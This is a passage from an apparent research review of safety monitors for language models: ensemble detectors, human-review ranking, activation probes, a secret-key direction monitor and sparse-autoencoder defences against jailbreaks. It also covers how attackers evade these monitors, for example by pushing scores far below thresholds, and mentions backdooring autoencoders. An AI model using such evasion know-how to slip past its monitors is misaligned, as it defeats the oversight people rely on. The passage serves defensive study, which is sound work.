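The same logic applies to separate detectors. If each of K detectors catches an attack with probability p and their errors are independent, at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Three independent detectors that each catch 60% of attacks would together catch about 94%. In practice, detectors trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested up to three detectors and found that the benefit levelled off, but didn't test whether adding more increases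 the effort an attacker needs.

Human review can catch some of the remaining errors. Mei and Ma ranked decisions by how far the score was on the correct side of the threshold after ordinary changes to the prompt. Reviewing the lowest-ranked 20% would have caught 89% of errors for Gemma and 93% for Llama. But the ranking used the correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have for live requests. Without them, the operator could review only decisions with scores close to the threshold, and an attacker could avoid review by pushing the score far below it.

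### Defences tested against informed attackers

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it. The defences tested against such attackers protect other kinds of monitor, or the model itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitors that read latents.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads hidden states while the model writes its reply. On Llama, it caught 65% of the attacks selected to avoid it, and on Mistral it caught none of the attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In another Llama test, the probe stopped every attack and every harmless request, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

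Aremu, Ognev and colleagues had better results with a secret key. They choose a random direction w and fine-tune the model so that its hidden states point towards w when it writes something harmful and away from w otherwise. The monitor measures the cosine of the angle between each hidden state h and w:

similarity = h · w / (|h| · |w|)

It then averages the similarity over the reply, giving later tokens more weight. Making a hidden state longer has no effect because the formula divides by its length. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can practise only against copies with different keys, and attacks on those copies often fail against the real monitor.

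At a false-alarm rate of 1%, attacks evaded this method less than half as often as they evaded the other monitors. It still missed 34 to 68% of harmful replies from four types of jailbreak that weren't designed to avoid it. These rates seem high compared with the result for informed attackers, probably because the two tests count successful attacks differently. The method also requires the operator to fine-tune the model and keep the key secret. A similar approach might work for latents, but publicly available autoencoders have no secret for an operator to protect.

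An autoencoder can also protect the model directly. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the hidden state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so later layers received only what the active latents could express. Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-based jailbreak fell from 55% to 19%, and that of a second attack fell from 19% to 10%. According to the main text, the attackers designed their prompts against the protected models, but a figure caption describes the prompts as transferred from the unprotected ones, which would be a much easier test for the defense.

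Fewer active latents gave more protection. Jailbreaks designed on unprotected models succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 0.9% of the time with about 11 active latents and 21.2% of the time with about 310. A very sparse reconstruction also loses information the model needs for ordinary work, so some attacks may have failed only because the model became less capable.

These results don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the attackers had different goals. An attacker can mislead a monitor just by changing the latents, but a jailbreak has to get a harmful answer from a model that now depends on those latents. Inserting an autoencoder also gives a malicious publisher something new to alter. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines this risk for the decoder, whose output the rest of the model would use.
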